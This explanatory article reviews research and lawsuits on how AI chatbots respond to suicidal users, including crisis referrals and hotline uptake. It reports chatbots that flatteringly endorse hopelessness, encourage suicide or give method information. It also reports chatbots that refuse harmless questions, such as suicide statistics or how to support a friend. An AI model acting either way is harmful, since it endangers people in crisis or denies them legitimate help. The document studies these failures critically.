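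In 170 of the 240 conversations between a companion chatbot and a person with a suicide plan, the chatbot glorified or normalised suicide, encouraged the person to act, or gave harmful information about methods. These failures usually occurred together, and the chatbots seldom gave method information without also glorifying or normalising suicide. A chatbot that breaks the newsroom rule against one is likely to break the rule against the other.

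A chatbot could recognise the danger and still give harmful replies. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but produced five or more harmful instances in 82.5%. Across the general-purpose chatbots, better recognition was only weakly associated with fewer harmful replies (a correlation of −0.165). Improving only the detection of suicidal users may therefore leave most harmful replies unaddressed.

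These numbers depend on the judgement of one language model, GPT-5.4. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour and mostly agreed with them, but they did not rate how accurately GPT-5.4 applied them to the transcripts. GPT-5.4 might also favour GPT-5.5, which comes from the same company, but that can't explain the overall pattern, because Claude, from a competitor, had the lowest rate. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is more reliable than the exact percentages. Real users may also write differently from simulated ones, and companies often update these products without announcing it.

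Even with the safer systems, Liao and colleagues found at least one harmful behaviour in 48% of conversations with GPT-5.5 and 47% of those with Claude. They regard these as isolated errors, which fits the low averages of 2.1 and 1.4 instances per conversation, but a single harmful reply could still matter to someone in crisis.

### How a conversation comes to endorse hopelessness

A chatbot can gradually come to agree that someone's life is hopeless, with each reply going only slightly further than the last. Suppose a man writes that he is exhausted after years of looking for work. The chatbot replies, reasonably, that anyone would be tired. He writes that every application has failed, and it agrees that the system is unfair. He then writes that nothing will ever change. A listener should now question the prediction, because he has moved from describing his past to being certain about his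 future. But the chatbot has agreed with him so far, and if it keeps agreeing, it will tell him that he knows his own life best. If he then writes that his family would be better off without him, the chatbot will have already accepted the premises behind that conclusion.

Training inclines chatbots to agree with users. A chatbot also writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, so the user's despair and its own earlier agreement both make further agreement more likely. A companion chatbot may also have instructions to play a devoted friend.

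Safe-messaging rules for single articles don't cover endorsement of suicide that builds up over a conversation. An editor can read a finished story and remove the sentence that makes suicide look like a solution. A conversation may contain no such sentence, because the endorsement is spread across many replies, some of which would be kind and appropriate in another context. The meaning of a reply also depends on what the user has said. "That makes sense" is harmless after a complaint about work but dangerous after a statement that death would be a relief.

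Asking a language model to check its own replies may not solve the problem. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* summarises another 2025 study by McBain's group, in which three models rated possible replies to suicidal people. All three rated the replies more favourably than expert suicidologists did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored better than trained mental health professionals, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about as well as untrained school staff. Those models are old, but a model that rates replies too leniently would miss replies that sound warm and concede too much.

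Liao and colleagues confirmed in a test that companion chatbots validate harmful beliefs, on average about twice per conversation with someone who had suicidal thoughts and nearly three times with someone who had a plan. The test doesn't show whether longer conversations make this worse, because all the conversations were the same length. To find out, researchers would need to compare replies after five, 50 and 500 turns in conversations that are otherwise identical.

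### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Bereaved families have alleged in court that chatbots mishandled both method questions and suicidal reasoning. Any suicide has many contributing factors, so a court could find at most that a chatbot was one of them.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Her lawyers describe the suit as the first wrongful-death case against an AI company in the United States. She alleged that her son had become dependent on a companion chatbot playing a fictional character, and that it had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. The company and Google agreed to settle with the family in January 2026, so no trial established whether the allegations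 were true.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes them as alleging that it also validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". They also accuse the company of failing to warn parents about known dangers.

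OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown significant risk factors for years before he used it. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* adds that the company accuses the family of quoting the chats selectively and says he broke its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the teenager had used ChatGPT exactly as the company had programmed it to work.

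The 100 referrals are consistent with the alleged validation, because a chatbot can recommend help in one sentence and accept the user's reasoning in the next. Grok's results in the Singapore test show how easily a chatbot can recognize risk and still respond harmfully. If OpenAI's count is right, it is also unclear whether repeating the referral could achieve anything the earlier ones had not.

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others against OpenAI, over the Raines' opposition. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused all twelve until a trial judge was assigned, and decided only how the cases would proceed. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT endorsed suicidal ideation and told people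 how to harm themselves. Several also blame design choices, including its memory for intimate details and its tendency to mirror and affirm users' emotions.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes newer suits, including some by state attorneys general. One family's complaint resembles the gradual process described above. *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (LBCI, 2026) reports the parents' allegation that over three months, conversations about Stoic philosophy drifted towards nihilism and harmful ideas about death. Researchers can't use lawsuits to estimate how often this happens, because the suits start from a death, but they can use them to read long, real transcripts that they otherwise rarely see.

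### Refusing harmless questions

A chatbot that refused every message containing the word "suicide" would never give method information, but it would also turn away a student who needs the national suicide rate, a woman who lost her brother to suicide, and a father who wants to know how to talk to his daughter. Such refusals are common enough to count as a separate failure.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most cautious chatbot in McBain's test, but its caution did not depend on the risk. It did not answer when asked which American state has the highest suicide rate, which the government publishes. Ash has a similar weakness. It had the lowest share of harmful replies to the campaign group's prompts on suicide and self-harm, but it directly answered only 5% of the very-low-risk questions, compared with 100% for the three GPT-5 models. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's low rate could reflect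 either sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance.

One example is a user who asks how many Americans die by suicide each year. A chatbot might respond indirectly by calling the question important and asking what prompted it. Asking is reasonable on a mental health app, whose users are more likely than most people to be at risk. But the chatbot could give the number first and then ask, because someone who gets only a question back may feel under suspicion and stop talking.

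People who want to help someone else can meet the same obstacle. In *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots in 2023 and seven in 2024 how to support a suicidal friend, which is also how some teenagers ask about themselves. The 2024 answers included more about warning signs and ways to support a person in crisis. However, Microsoft's Copilot tried three times to change the subject and made the user start again. It also broke the guideline on images by producing an unrequested picture of a suicide. These models are long out of date, but the example shows that an overcautious chatbot can still be unsafe.

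Bereavement and prevention are the hardest subjects for a crude filter, because the people asking often have to mention a method. A widow may describe how her husband died. A mother whose son has attempted suicide may ask how to make their home safer, and the reasons for keeping people away from lethal means are also reasons to help her. The chatbot can explain why keeping lethal means at a distance matters, suggest going through the house with her son's doctor, and help her plan what to say to him, all without ranking or explaining methods. If a rule meant to limit access to lethal means leads the chatbot to refuse, it makes limiting her son's access harder.

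A single wrong refusal usually does less damage than a single answer about methods, but refusals affect many more people. They may also teach users that suicide is a forbidden subject, when suicide prevention organisations have spent decades saying the opposite. Wrongly refusing is a different fault from withdrawing from a conversation as the risk rises, though someone in distress may experience both as rejection.

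Companies have stronger reasons to avoid harmful answers than unhelpful refusals. A harmful answer leaves a transcript that a family can take to court, while a person who gives up seeking help after a refusal leaves almost no trace. Many safety tests have the same bias. A chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score if researchers count only dangerous replies.

A fairer test would report both how often a chatbot declines the questions clinicians consider most dangerous and how often it answers the ones they consider harmless. On the 30 questions, GPT-5 scored 100% on both measures. Ash declined 100% of the most dangerous questions but answered only 5% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.1 declined 86% and answered 100%. These rates don't cover medium-risk questions, where the right reply depends on who is asking and why. For those, clinicians would have to rate whole replies, including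 whether the chatbot asked the person anything before deciding whether to answer.

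## Asking about suicide and continuing the conversation

Editors try to keep suicide out of headlines and off the front page, but that rule is only about how prominently the media display a story. A chatbot that avoids the subject altogether misapplies the rule. Clinicians learn to ask patients about suicide in plain words, and the World Health Organization's media guide itself calls it a myth that talking about suicide encourages it.

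Many doctors have believed the myth too. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey in which 23% of 170 German primary-care doctors would not assess suicide risk in older depressed patients because they worried about encouraging suicidal thoughts. In another survey, a third of 103 English GPs believed that questions about suicidal behaviour could induce thoughts of self-harm.

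### Evidence on whether asking does harm

The best-known trial took place in six high schools in New York State between 2002 and 2004. Madelyn Gould and her colleagues describe it in *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (2005), where "iatrogenic" means caused by the care itself. They randomly assigned classes, totaling 2,342 students, to a survey with or without questions about suicide. A second survey two days later found suicidal ideation in 4.7% of the students who had been asked about suicide in the first survey and 3.9% of those who had not (P = 0.49). The two groups were also about equally distressed, both right after the first survey and two days later.

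The gap of 0.8 points could easily be chance, but the trial can't rule out a small harm. Based on the P value, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1.5 points lower to 3 points higher. The results for students at higher risk are more reassuring. Depressed students who saw the questions were less distressed than those who did not, and students who had previously attempted suicide were less suicidal if they saw the questions. Gould told PsychiatryOnline that being asked may have been a relief.

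Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 papers published between 2001 and 2013, none of which reported a statistically significant rise in suicidal ideation among people asked about suicide. They also suggest that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal ideation. The evidence for that is weaker, because several of the studies tested much more than asking a question, such as telephone counselling or a school education programme. Dazzi and colleagues also write that students in Gould's trial who were asked about suicide were less distressed, but this was true only of the depressed students.

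One study in the review comes closer to isolating the effect of an assessment. Researchers asked 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts to rate how suicidal they felt before and after each research session. The ratings rose in 16.4% of the 764 sessions and fell in 17.5%.

DeCou and Schumann's meta-analysis, *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017), pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm from assessing suicidality. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, pooled 18 studies with just over 13,000 participants, according to The Mental Elf. They found a small fall in suicidal ideation (standardised difference −0.13) and lower odds of suicidal behaviour (odds ratio 0.71). But they describe the fall in ideation as a before-to-after change, and people who join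 a study during a bad period often improve anyway.

Studies can avoid this problem by comparing people who were asked about suicide with people who were not. *What's the harm in asking?* pooled eight such studies and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-harm or distress. This suggests that asking does no detectable harm on average, though it is less certain whether asking helps.

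Some newer studies have tested repeated questions that people answer on their own, which is closer to using a chatbot. *Asking preadolescents about suicide*, published in January 2026, describes a year of screening questions sent by text or email to 192 children aged 8 to 12. Children with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour received them weekly, and the others received them monthly. The study found no evidence that repeated screening increased suicidal thoughts, but it had no unscreened comparison group.

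Adults in worse health have given more mixed reports. Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues questioned 82 people with current suicidal ideation four times a day for three weeks (*Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, 2023). Participants' mood ratings did not change in response to the questions, but 18% said afterwards that the questions had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with more severe symptoms were more likely to report ill effects. In *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, some high-risk participants said that such surveys had intensified or triggered suicidal thoughts. The effect faded within hours, and nobody reported that it influenced their plans or behaviour.

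*Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter replying to Dazzi and colleagues, objects that researchers can never rule out harm to a particular participant. That is true, but they can't rule out harm from not asking either. The reports from high-risk participants are a better reason to be careful. They suggest that a chatbot should ask about suicide when something the user says calls for it, and not repeat the question in every reply.

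### Tests of a chatbot that asks

Nearly all of this evidence concerns questions asked by a person or on a questionnaire. The closest thing to a direct test of a chatbot involved Jaspr Health, a tablet app for suicidal patients in emergency departments. Its chatbot takes the patient through a suicide assessment based on a clinical interview, discusses keeping lethal means at a distance, and helps the patient write a plan for future crises.

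In *Using a Tablet-Based App to Deliver Evidence-Based Practices for Suicidal Patients*, Dimeff, Jobes and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 14 patients to the app and 17 to usual care. Distress and agitation fell more in the app group, and no adverse events occurred. But the trial was very small, the app's developers ran it, and a researcher sat in the room throughout. The app also includes coping exercises and videos of people who have recovered, so the benefit may owe little to the questions.

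Dimeff, Koerner and colleagues (2024), in *A Suicide Prevention Digital Technology for Individuals Experiencing an Acute Suicide Crisis*, followed 962 patients who received the app as part of routine care in ten emergency departments. Staff assigned the full suicide assessment to 470 of them, and 348 completed it. Again there were no adverse events. Distress was lower after people used the app, but the study had no control group.

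These studies show that acutely suicidal people in a hospital will answer a chatbot's questions without obvious harm. A general-purpose chatbot differs because it words its own questions and the user may be alone at home. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to a general-purpose chatbot that asks about suicide or one that does not.

### What a sound reply contains

Clinicians and researchers have proposed several largely overlapping descriptions of a good reply. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz et al., 2025) rated replies on five elements: naming the risk, showing empathy, encouraging the person to seek support, giving a specific resource, and inviting them to continue. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar et al., 2026) tested a protocol that clinicians on the research team helped to write. In an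 interview for *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself, said she wants chatbots to act less like therapists and more like bridges to human support.

Together with research on how clinicians ask about suicide, their advice suggests six steps:

1. Acknowledge what the person said. One or two sentences about their own situation are better than general sympathy.
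2. Ask directly whether they are thinking about suicide. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* found that psychiatrists tend to ask in the negative, along the lines of "You're not thinking about suicide, are you?", which makes patients more likely to say no. A quarter of patients told a story instead of answering yes or no, and the story often showed that they were in two minds.
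3. Find out how immediate the danger is. Whiteside distinguishes someone who plans to act today from someone whose thoughts come and go. One hospital screening tool, described in *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*, follows any yes by asking whether the patient is having such thoughts right now. A no is not an all-clear, since most people who die by suicide have denied suicidal thoughts, according to AusDoc's *Landmark study shakes long-held view on risks of suicide ideation*.
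4. Encourage distance from any means of suicide. The chatbot can ask the person to put anything they might use out of reach, or to have someone else keep it, without asking what it is.
5. Involve another person. This may be a crisis line, a friend or relative, or emergency services if the danger is immediate.
6. Keep talking. The chatbot can end with a question or an offer, and be honest that it is an AI and can't contact anyone on the person's behalf.

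The order should change if someone is about to act. Under Goel and colleagues' protocol, a crisis reply should be under about 150 words and direct the person to emergency services, a crisis line and someone who can be with them. It should leave out coping exercises and general advice, and end by asking whether the person is safe now. Neither this protocol nor Judd and colleagues' list includes the fourth step, reducing access to means. This is a serious omission, because Whiteside counts that step among the most effective prevention strategies.

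The fifth step may fail if the chatbot doesn't ask why the person hasn't already told someone. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein et al., 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used a chatbot for emotional support. The most common reason for turning to AI, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry anyone, and 21% feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant had a husband with Alzheimer's disease and nobody to look after him if she went into hospital. For her, the most useful next step might be to work out who could stay with him.

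Participants whose chatbots had suggested a friend, relative or peer were also more likely to report contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). The survey can't show that the suggestion led them to do so. People with friends to call may mention them more often, which gives the chatbot someone to suggest.

Whiteside also wants the chatbot to repeat "I'm a machine" every time. Of the users surveyed, 88% called honesty about a chatbot's limits very or extremely important. But people who got generic or repetitive replies more often also reported worse outcomes, and a disclaimer in every message could soon come across the same way. It would be better to state the limit that matters at that moment, such as that the chatbot can't check on the person tomorrow.

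### Two replies to the same message

Suppose a man in the United States tells a general-purpose chatbot late at night that he can't see the point of going on. He adds that he hasn't told his sister because she has enough to worry about.

A refusal-only reply might read, "I'm sorry you're feeling this way, but I can't help with this. Please call or text 988." The number is correct and nothing in the reply is dangerous, but it ends the conversation just after he has told someone how bad things are. It also ignores his sister, the one person he mentioned.

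A better reply might be, "That sounds exhausting, and thank you for telling me. When you say you can't see the point of going on, are you thinking about suicide?" He answers that he is, most nights. The chatbot asks whether he is having those thoughts now and whether he might act on them tonight. He says the thoughts are there, but he doesn't think he will do anything.

The chatbot could then write: "I'm taking this seriously. If there's anything nearby you might use to hurt yourself, please put it out of reach. You don't have to tell me what it is. I'm an AI, so I can't check on you tomorrow. Would you feel safe telling your sister? We could write her a short text together. You can also call or text 988 at any hour, and we can keep talking while you decide."

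If he had said he might act tonight, the chatbot should have asked him to call 911 or 988 immediately and to get someone to stay with him. The text to his sister would then have needed only a few words asking her to come.

### Fewer invitations to talk as risk builds up

Judd and colleagues found that OLMo-2-32b, an open model released in April 2025, became less likely to invite further conversation as users disclosed more. They wrote statements for five fictional clients, with each statement introducing one risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. In July 2025, 43 therapists and trainees put the statements into their own words, sent them to the model one at a time over seven turns, and rated every reply on the five elements.

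The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support, but only 14% of its 829 replies invited the person to continue the conversation. After seven turns, it was 16% as likely to do so as on the first turn. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance fell from about 5% to 0.8%. The model was also inconsistent about naming the risk. On the first turn, it had an estimated 85% chance of doing so for a message about past self-injury, but only 27% for one about past suicidal thoughts. It became more likely to name the risk over the seven turns.

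Every turn added another risk factor, so the study can't show whether the decline was due to the added risk or to the length of the conversation. To separate the two, researchers would need seven-turn conversations about something harmless. Only one person rated each reply, and the result from this one older model may not hold for current ones. Even so, a test that measured only empathy and general encouragement to seek help would have scored this model highly.

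### Reducing refusals is not enough

Goel and colleagues (October 2026) found that a chatbot can refuse less often and still give worse replies. They gave eight models more than 3,000 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm under four conditions: the post alone, with labels describing its signs of risk, with the clinicians' protocol, and with both.

A second model, GPT-5-nano, judged the replies. It counted a reply as a refusal if the chatbot declined to help, or offered only a referral or generic sympathy. It also checked for 29 possible problems, such as inattention, inaccurate information and uncritical agreement. The table shows the percentage of replies that were refusals, and the percentage that had at least one problem, when four of the models responded to posts from a Reddit forum about suicide.

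| Model | Refusals, post alone | Refusals, with labels | Refusals, with protocol | Problems, post alone | Problems, with labels | Problems, with protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5 | 18.6 | 10.7 | 49.3 | 59.4 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 55.5 | 71.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 17.8 | 18.6 | 2.2 |

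With the labels, Llama almost stopped refusing, but more of its replies had problems. Across the models, some of the new errors were irrelevant support services and needless advice to seek emergency help. Suppressing refusal inside two of the models also increased engagement, but usually led to more problems. The protocol reduced problems in 22 of 24 comparisons, as well as refusals in the models that refused most. These models evidently needed instructions on what to say more than help recognising risk.

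The size of the improvement partly reflects how the researchers measured it. In a crisis, the protocol calls for a short reply with little advice, which leaves less room for the 29 kinds of mistake the researchers counted. The posts were also single messages, mostly written for other people to read. The study can't show how well the protocol works over a long conversation, or whether it would make anyone feel better.

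### Whether avoidant replies deter people from seeking help

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that some companies design chatbots to withdraw in a crisis in order to limit their own liability. They say a teenager who opens up for the first time and gets a templated helpline message may feel dismissed and be less willing to try again. They propose that chatbots instead follow the example of community helpers, such as teachers and religious leaders who have trained to recognise a crisis, ask about it directly, stay engaged and help the person find support they would accept. A chatbot could, for instance, help someone practise calling a crisis line.

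The paper presents an argument without new data. Its central claim is plausible, but the paper offers no direct evidence that people who receive such a message seek less help afterwards. Several of its authors have worked for Microsoft, which makes chatbots, and two work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention. These ties are a reason to want independent evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong. The proposal is limited to adults and older adolescents. It calls for chatbots to recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objects.

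### What a chatbot cannot do

A clinician who asks about suicide can act on the answer. They can examine the patient, notice that he has been drinking, phone him the next day or arrange a hospital stay. A chatbot can't do any of this, and it may not know where he is. Most of the people in the studies that found asking to be safe were in contact with a school, a clinic or a research team, so the finding may not fully apply to someone who has told only a chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

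Chatbots may also handle the conversation badly. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a test of 29 commercial chatbots, none of which responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. In *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy*, psychotherapists acted out 12 high-risk scenarios with an avatar based on GPT-4o, and 29% of the conversations contained problematic responses. Newer models may well do better, but staying in a conversation longer gives a chatbot more chances to make a mistake.

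Even a good conversation could do harm if it replaces human help. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people whose chatbots more often encouraged them to keep talking relied on AI somewhat more (a correlation of 0.24) and were slightly more likely to use it instead of human support (0.19). The analysis adjusted for distress and frequency of use, but people who already prefer a chatbot may also prompt more of this encouragement. Most participants were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, yet a majority of that group said AI had replaced some of their care. Sixteen percent of participants used AI as their only support, and 70% of those people had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

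People at higher risk were also less keen on being passed to someone else. Participants ranked six possible replies to a statement of suicidal intent. On average, those with no recent suicidal thoughts clearly preferred replies that gave resources or connected them to a person, while those with two or more signs of risk had almost no preference. Opinion was split on a warm handoff, in which the chatbot connects the user directly to a human helper: about 22% ranked an immediate connection first and 25% ranked it last. Participants were responding to an imagined situation, and what people prefer may not be what keeps them safe. But a user who doesn't want a handoff can close the app, so the chatbot has to offer human help in a way the user will accept.

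How long a chatbot should keep talking with someone about suicide, and for what purpose, depends on how immediate the danger is. Conversation may save a life if it delays an attempt until the crisis eases, but it may contribute to a death if it delays a call for help while the danger grows. Someone with passing thoughts of suicide may have time to talk through what is wrong and whom they could tell. If someone is close to acting, every reply should help them reach a person.

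The chatbot doesn't have to end the conversation at that point. Whiteside suggests it could say "Let's get you through the next 10 minutes", connect the person to 988, and offer ways to lower their stress while they are on the line.

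## Whether showing a hotline number leads people to use it

Chatbots generally don't put users through to a crisis line. They give a scripted referral and leave the user to make contact. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, to Samaritans in the UK, and to the directory findahelpline.com elsewhere. Talking to a crisis line tends to lower distress and suicidal thoughts in the short term, as Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, found, so it matters how many people get through. For that to happen:

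1. The message has to appear when the user needs it.
2. The number has to be right for the user's country.
3. The user has to read it.
4. The user has to make contact.
5. Someone has to answer.

Losses at each step multiply. If every step worked 80% of the time, only 33 of 100 users would end up talking to someone.

A tailored referral is adapted to the person, especially to their reasons for not wanting to call. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that does this with simple if-then rules. A warm handoff goes further by sparing the user from making contact alone. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need a connection to someone trained in assessing suicide risk. She was commenting on the case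 of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide. ChatGPT had recommended 988 to Rottenberg, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

### Whether the message appears

Current chatbots almost always respond with a referral when a user plainly states suicidal thoughts. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September. The first reply contained a referral in all but eight conversations.

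Chatbots are less reliable when the user only hints at distress. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on more than 50,000 conversations simulated by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Most models were too willing to help with farewell notes or fiction about suicide, even when the user's distress should have been clear. Zuromski and colleagues also describe research in which chatbots sometimes displayed crisis resources in lower-risk scenarios but missed more obvious cases of high risk.

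A separate detector can catch some of what the chatbot misses. Anthropic uses a small AI model to scan Claude.ai conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts, including in fictional scenarios, and shows a banner with crisis resources when the model finds them. Detectors miss cases too, but in the audit of Ash, the chatbot caught most of what its detector had missed, so having both is safer than relying on either alone.

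A usage limit can prevent a chatbot from replying. In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, Hepburn tested Claude with a message saying that she was suicidal and needed help. She got a notice that she had reached her message limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, until 1 p.m. and might be able to continue with another model.

According to Anthropic's help pages, people who reach a usage limit and haven't enabled extra paid usage still see an error message with the time when they can use Claude again. It is unclear whether someone who writes about suicide at that point now sees any crisis information. The crisis banner comes from a system separate from Claude, so it could in principle appear even when the chatbot is unavailable. A simpler solution is to put a helpline link in every limit notice. A scripted message is a poor substitute for a good reply, but here the user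 would otherwise get no reply.

### Whether the number is right

In a 2025 test, Wojciech Pichowicz and two colleagues in Poland sent 29 chatbots increasingly serious messages, and none responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that 24 of the chatbots were meant for mental health care and five were general-purpose. Twenty-three suggested emergency help, but 18 of those first gave numbers for another country.

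Most of the wrong hotline numbers the chatbots gave were American, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. Even after the researchers told the chatbots where the user was, only just over half gave the right number. Someone in crisis who calls a number that doesn't work may not go back to the chatbot, give their location and try again.

The test's pass mark is open to question. Pichowicz says a chatbot in this situation should tell the user "I cannot help you. Call professional help immediately", which is close to the refusal-only reply that other researchers criticise. The finding about wrong numbers doesn't depend on this disagreement.

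Hotline numbers can also go out of date. PsyPost notes that in the 2025 RAND test, ChatGPT gave an old American hotline number instead of 988.

The largest companies have since changed how they supply these details. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes local helplines that users can message with one click. OpenAI introduced this feature with ThroughLine, an organisation that specialises in online crisis support and also supplies the country-specific details in Anthropic's banner. Wrong-country numbers should therefore be rarer in these apps than in Pichowicz's test, but smaller apps may still rely on whatever number the model produces. Nepal and colleagues found that 99.8% of first referrals named a specific resource, but they did not check whether it suited the user, who had no stated location.

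### Search pages and social media

Search engines and social networks also show crisis lines automatically. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) cites American reports that search banners have in some instances increased calls to the hotline by 10%, more than the rise linked to Logic's song. But we can't tell from this figure what share of the people who saw a banner called. The paper also cites eye-tracking research on "banner blindness", the tendency to ignore anything on a page that looks like a banner.

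For 16 days in 2019, the researchers paid for an ad that appeared when Americans searched Google for suicide-related terms and led to a page with a link to the national hotline. Google showed the ad 16,505 times. People clicked it 664 times and made 101 calls, or about one call for every 163 times the ad appeared.

One person may have seen the ad several times, and a hotline banner probably appeared above it on many of these pages, so the share of people who called after seeing either must have been higher. But the study had no control group, and some of the 101 callers might have called anyway.

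In a second campaign, in Australia in 2022, the ad led to a broader website with recovery stories, calming activities and support services. People clicked the ad after 6.3% of searches for help with suicidal thoughts, but after only 3.5% of searches that expressed such thoughts directly. This fits a pattern researchers call help negation, in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help. The few who did click after expressing suicidal thoughts used the site at least as much as the others, so the difficulty was getting them to click.

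In *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources*, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned social media users whom the platforms had flagged as possibly in crisis to see either the 988 number or a one-minute interactive exercise with resources. Later, 39% of those shown the number said they had used the resources offered, compared with 78% of the exercise group, whose hopelessness also fell slightly more. That is a very large difference for a one-minute exercise, and it rests entirely on self-reports from about 150 people. One of the researchers worked for Koko, the organisation that provided the exercise.

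### The Koko trial

The same organisation, Koko, had already hosted a larger trial on its anonymous network, where users, mostly teenagers and young adults, posted about their troubles and helped one another. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the service in 2017. The trial included only the 1,580 users whose posts a classifier, sometimes backed by human moderators, later flagged as signs of a possible crisis.

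Koko showed users in both groups a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem, which was in effect a scripted referral. The 805 users in the control group then carried on as usual. Koko asked the 775 in the other group to be honest about how likely they were to try the services. Only about a fifth said "very likely", and the rest saw a menu of common worries and could tap one to read a short reply. For example, users who feared a visit from the police could read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

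Several hours later, Koko asked both groups whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the group with the menu said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. But only 41.3% of users answered. If everyone who didn't answer had used nothing, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%. On that assumption, the extra step would have led one more person to use a service for every 23 who received it.

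Because users were randomly assigned, the extra step probably changed what people reported, but it is less certain that it changed what they did. Among users who had told Koko that the classifier was wrong and they weren't in crisis, 40.7% later said they had used a crisis service, about the same share as in the control group. The researchers suspect that some of these users had denied a real crisis. People may also have answered yes after merely opening a link, because the question asked only whether they had "tried" a resource.

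The trial also can't show which part of the extra step worked. Users who read about more worries were no more likely to use a service, so asking users about their intentions may have mattered as much as the information. Morris co-founded Koko, which is another reason for independent researchers to repeat the trial.

### A Dutch trial that counted clicks

About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. Around 70% score in the severe range, yet fewer than 10% of all test-takers go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

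Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who did not expect to contact the helpline. Everyone chose a reason for their reluctance. Half then read the usual advice, and the other half read a message written for their chosen reason, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help. At the end, everyone could press either an "exit" button or a "helpline" button.

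The tailored message had no detectable effect on whether people pressed "helpline". Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who read the tailored message pressed it, compared with 35.7% of those who read the usual advice (odds ratio 0.87, interval 0.64 to 1.18). However, the people who read the tailored message said they were more likely to contact the helpline later, so the message would have appeared to work if the trial had relied on their answers.

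The two trials don't directly contradict each other. The Dutch trial tested only the tailored text, because both of its groups had to name their reason, whereas only one of the Koko groups was asked anything. Some people who pressed "exit" may also have called later. Still, the Dutch result should lower our confidence in the Koko result, because a click records something the person did. A click doesn't prove that they made contact, though, since someone can press the button and then close the page.

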